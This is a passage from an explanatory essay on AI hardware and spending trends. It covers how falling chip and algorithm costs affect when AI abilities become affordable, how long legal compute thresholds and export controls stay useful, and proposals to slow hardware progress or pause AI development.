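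Investors prefer to increase spending in steps and see what each step earns before taking the next, so spending grows more slowly when each step takes longer. OpenAI had computing hardware worth over $15 billion in 2025, and the value of that hardware was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

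Some projects have been much faster than these estimates. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the extra delay could be half as long as it assumed. There is also little sign of a slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing spending was tripling each year, though this may not be directly comparable with the earlier figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle either. But both studies concern the next few years, and neither explains how spending could multiply for decades.

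### What each hardware future would change

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both make an AI ability affordable sooner. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly drop to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for scores in the top group and 1.7-fold for those in the bottom group.

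Suppose an AI system can do a job, but at a thousand times the price customers would pay. The table shows how long the price would take to fall to what they would pay, ignoring competition.

| Price-performance doubles every | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 4.8 years | 11 years | 20 years |
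| 4 years | 5.4 years | 16 years | 40 years |
| Never | 6.3 years | 26 years | never |

If algorithms keep improving as fast as they do now, a complete halt in hardware progress would delay the job by only a year or two. If algorithmic progress slowed to the rate Cotra assumed, the same halt would delay it by 15 years compared with hardware's old rate of improvement.

The gap between rich and poor developers depends more on spending than on chip progress. When spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, the gap between those runs and what a university with a fixed budget can afford also grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 500-fold in five years. Hernandez and Brown mention a proposal, made for this reason, that governments pay for academics' computing. If spending on the largest runs grew only as fast as the economy, the university would fall behind by about 3 per cent a year,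 however fast chips improved.

Users of the best models face a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running these models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models got bigger and did more reasoning. People who can wait do much better, since by one Epoch AI measure, models that anyone can download are only six or seven months behind the best private ones at cybersecurity tasks.

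Hardware progress also affects how long legal compute thresholds remain useful. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models need the strictest oversight. A training run of that size costs $42 million on H100s. In ten years, the cost would fall to about $1.3 million if price-performance doubled every two years, the old rate, but only to about $7 million if it doubled every four. Epoch AI has projected that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

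Better algorithms also make the same threshold less effective, because a model can be among the best in the world without reaching it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that change would offset only about two years of progress.

A slower hardware trend weakens export controls on the newest chips, though it keeps a limit on total operations effective for longer. A country that can't buy new chips falls behind as fast as everyone else's chips improve. After five years, new chips would be 5.7 times better value than its own if price-performance doubled every two years, the old rate, but only 2.4 times better if it doubled every four.

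### Slowing the trend on purpose

Governments could also try to slow the hardware trend. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains how in *Slowing Moore's Law*. The essay focuses on simulating whole human brains, which would need enormous computing power and which some people consider dangerous, but its argument applies to any technology that depends on cheap chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories are too large, expensive and power-hungry to hide. Governments acting together could therefore slow progress by withdrawing research subsidies or regulating the factories. Gwern thinks small groups could not do it, and rejects terrorism as ineffective.

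Gwern argues that the trend's survival for more than 60 years doesn't show that it is very hard to stop, because nobody has seriously tried and governments have mostly subsidised it. Regulation might also drive production into smaller, scattered factories, but their chips would be more expensive, which is what the regulators would want.

Gwern's best evidence that a setback can last comes from hard drives. In 2011, floods in Thailand struck an area with about a quarter of the world's production capacity. A drive that had cost $51 in March 2011 should have cost about half as much a year later, but an equivalent one cost $100. Gwern expected prices to resume their old rate of decline from this higher level, but by August 2014 a dollar bought only 33 gigabytes, not the 79 he had predicted. The floods probably don't explain all of this, because the industry was also merging into three companies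 and customers were moving to tablets. But the case counts against the idea that research carries on during a disruption and prices then catch up.

The economic cost is a more serious objection. Expensive chips would hurt everyone who uses computers, including people in poor countries, and Gwern accepts that slower growth would lead to deaths. He says a policy of slowing hardware would need a very solid case, which he does not try to make. Slower hardware could also change which kind of AI comes first, because it would hold back brain simulation more than systems that depend on clever algorithms. It is unclear which is safer.

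At these growth rates, if regulators froze the price-performance of chips but let companies go on buying more of them, effective compute would take 2.9 years to grow a thousandfold instead of 2.5. A five-month delay is too small a benefit for such a costly policy. Limiting the number of chips that factories make would slow AI much more, because it would restrict what the extra spending could buy.

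More recent proposals target AI development directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports the aim but thinks loss is a poor basis for the limits. OpenAI's o3 is more capable than its GPT-4.5 but has a worse loss, so a limit could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. Kaplan would add tests of finished models and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

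Chips would keep improving during a pause in AI development. If they improved at the old rate, a dollar would buy 5.7 times as much computing after a five-year pause, a gain equal to about eight months of today's growth in effective compute. Developers who also stockpiled chips or kept improving their algorithms would have far more effective compute to help them catch up when the pause ended.
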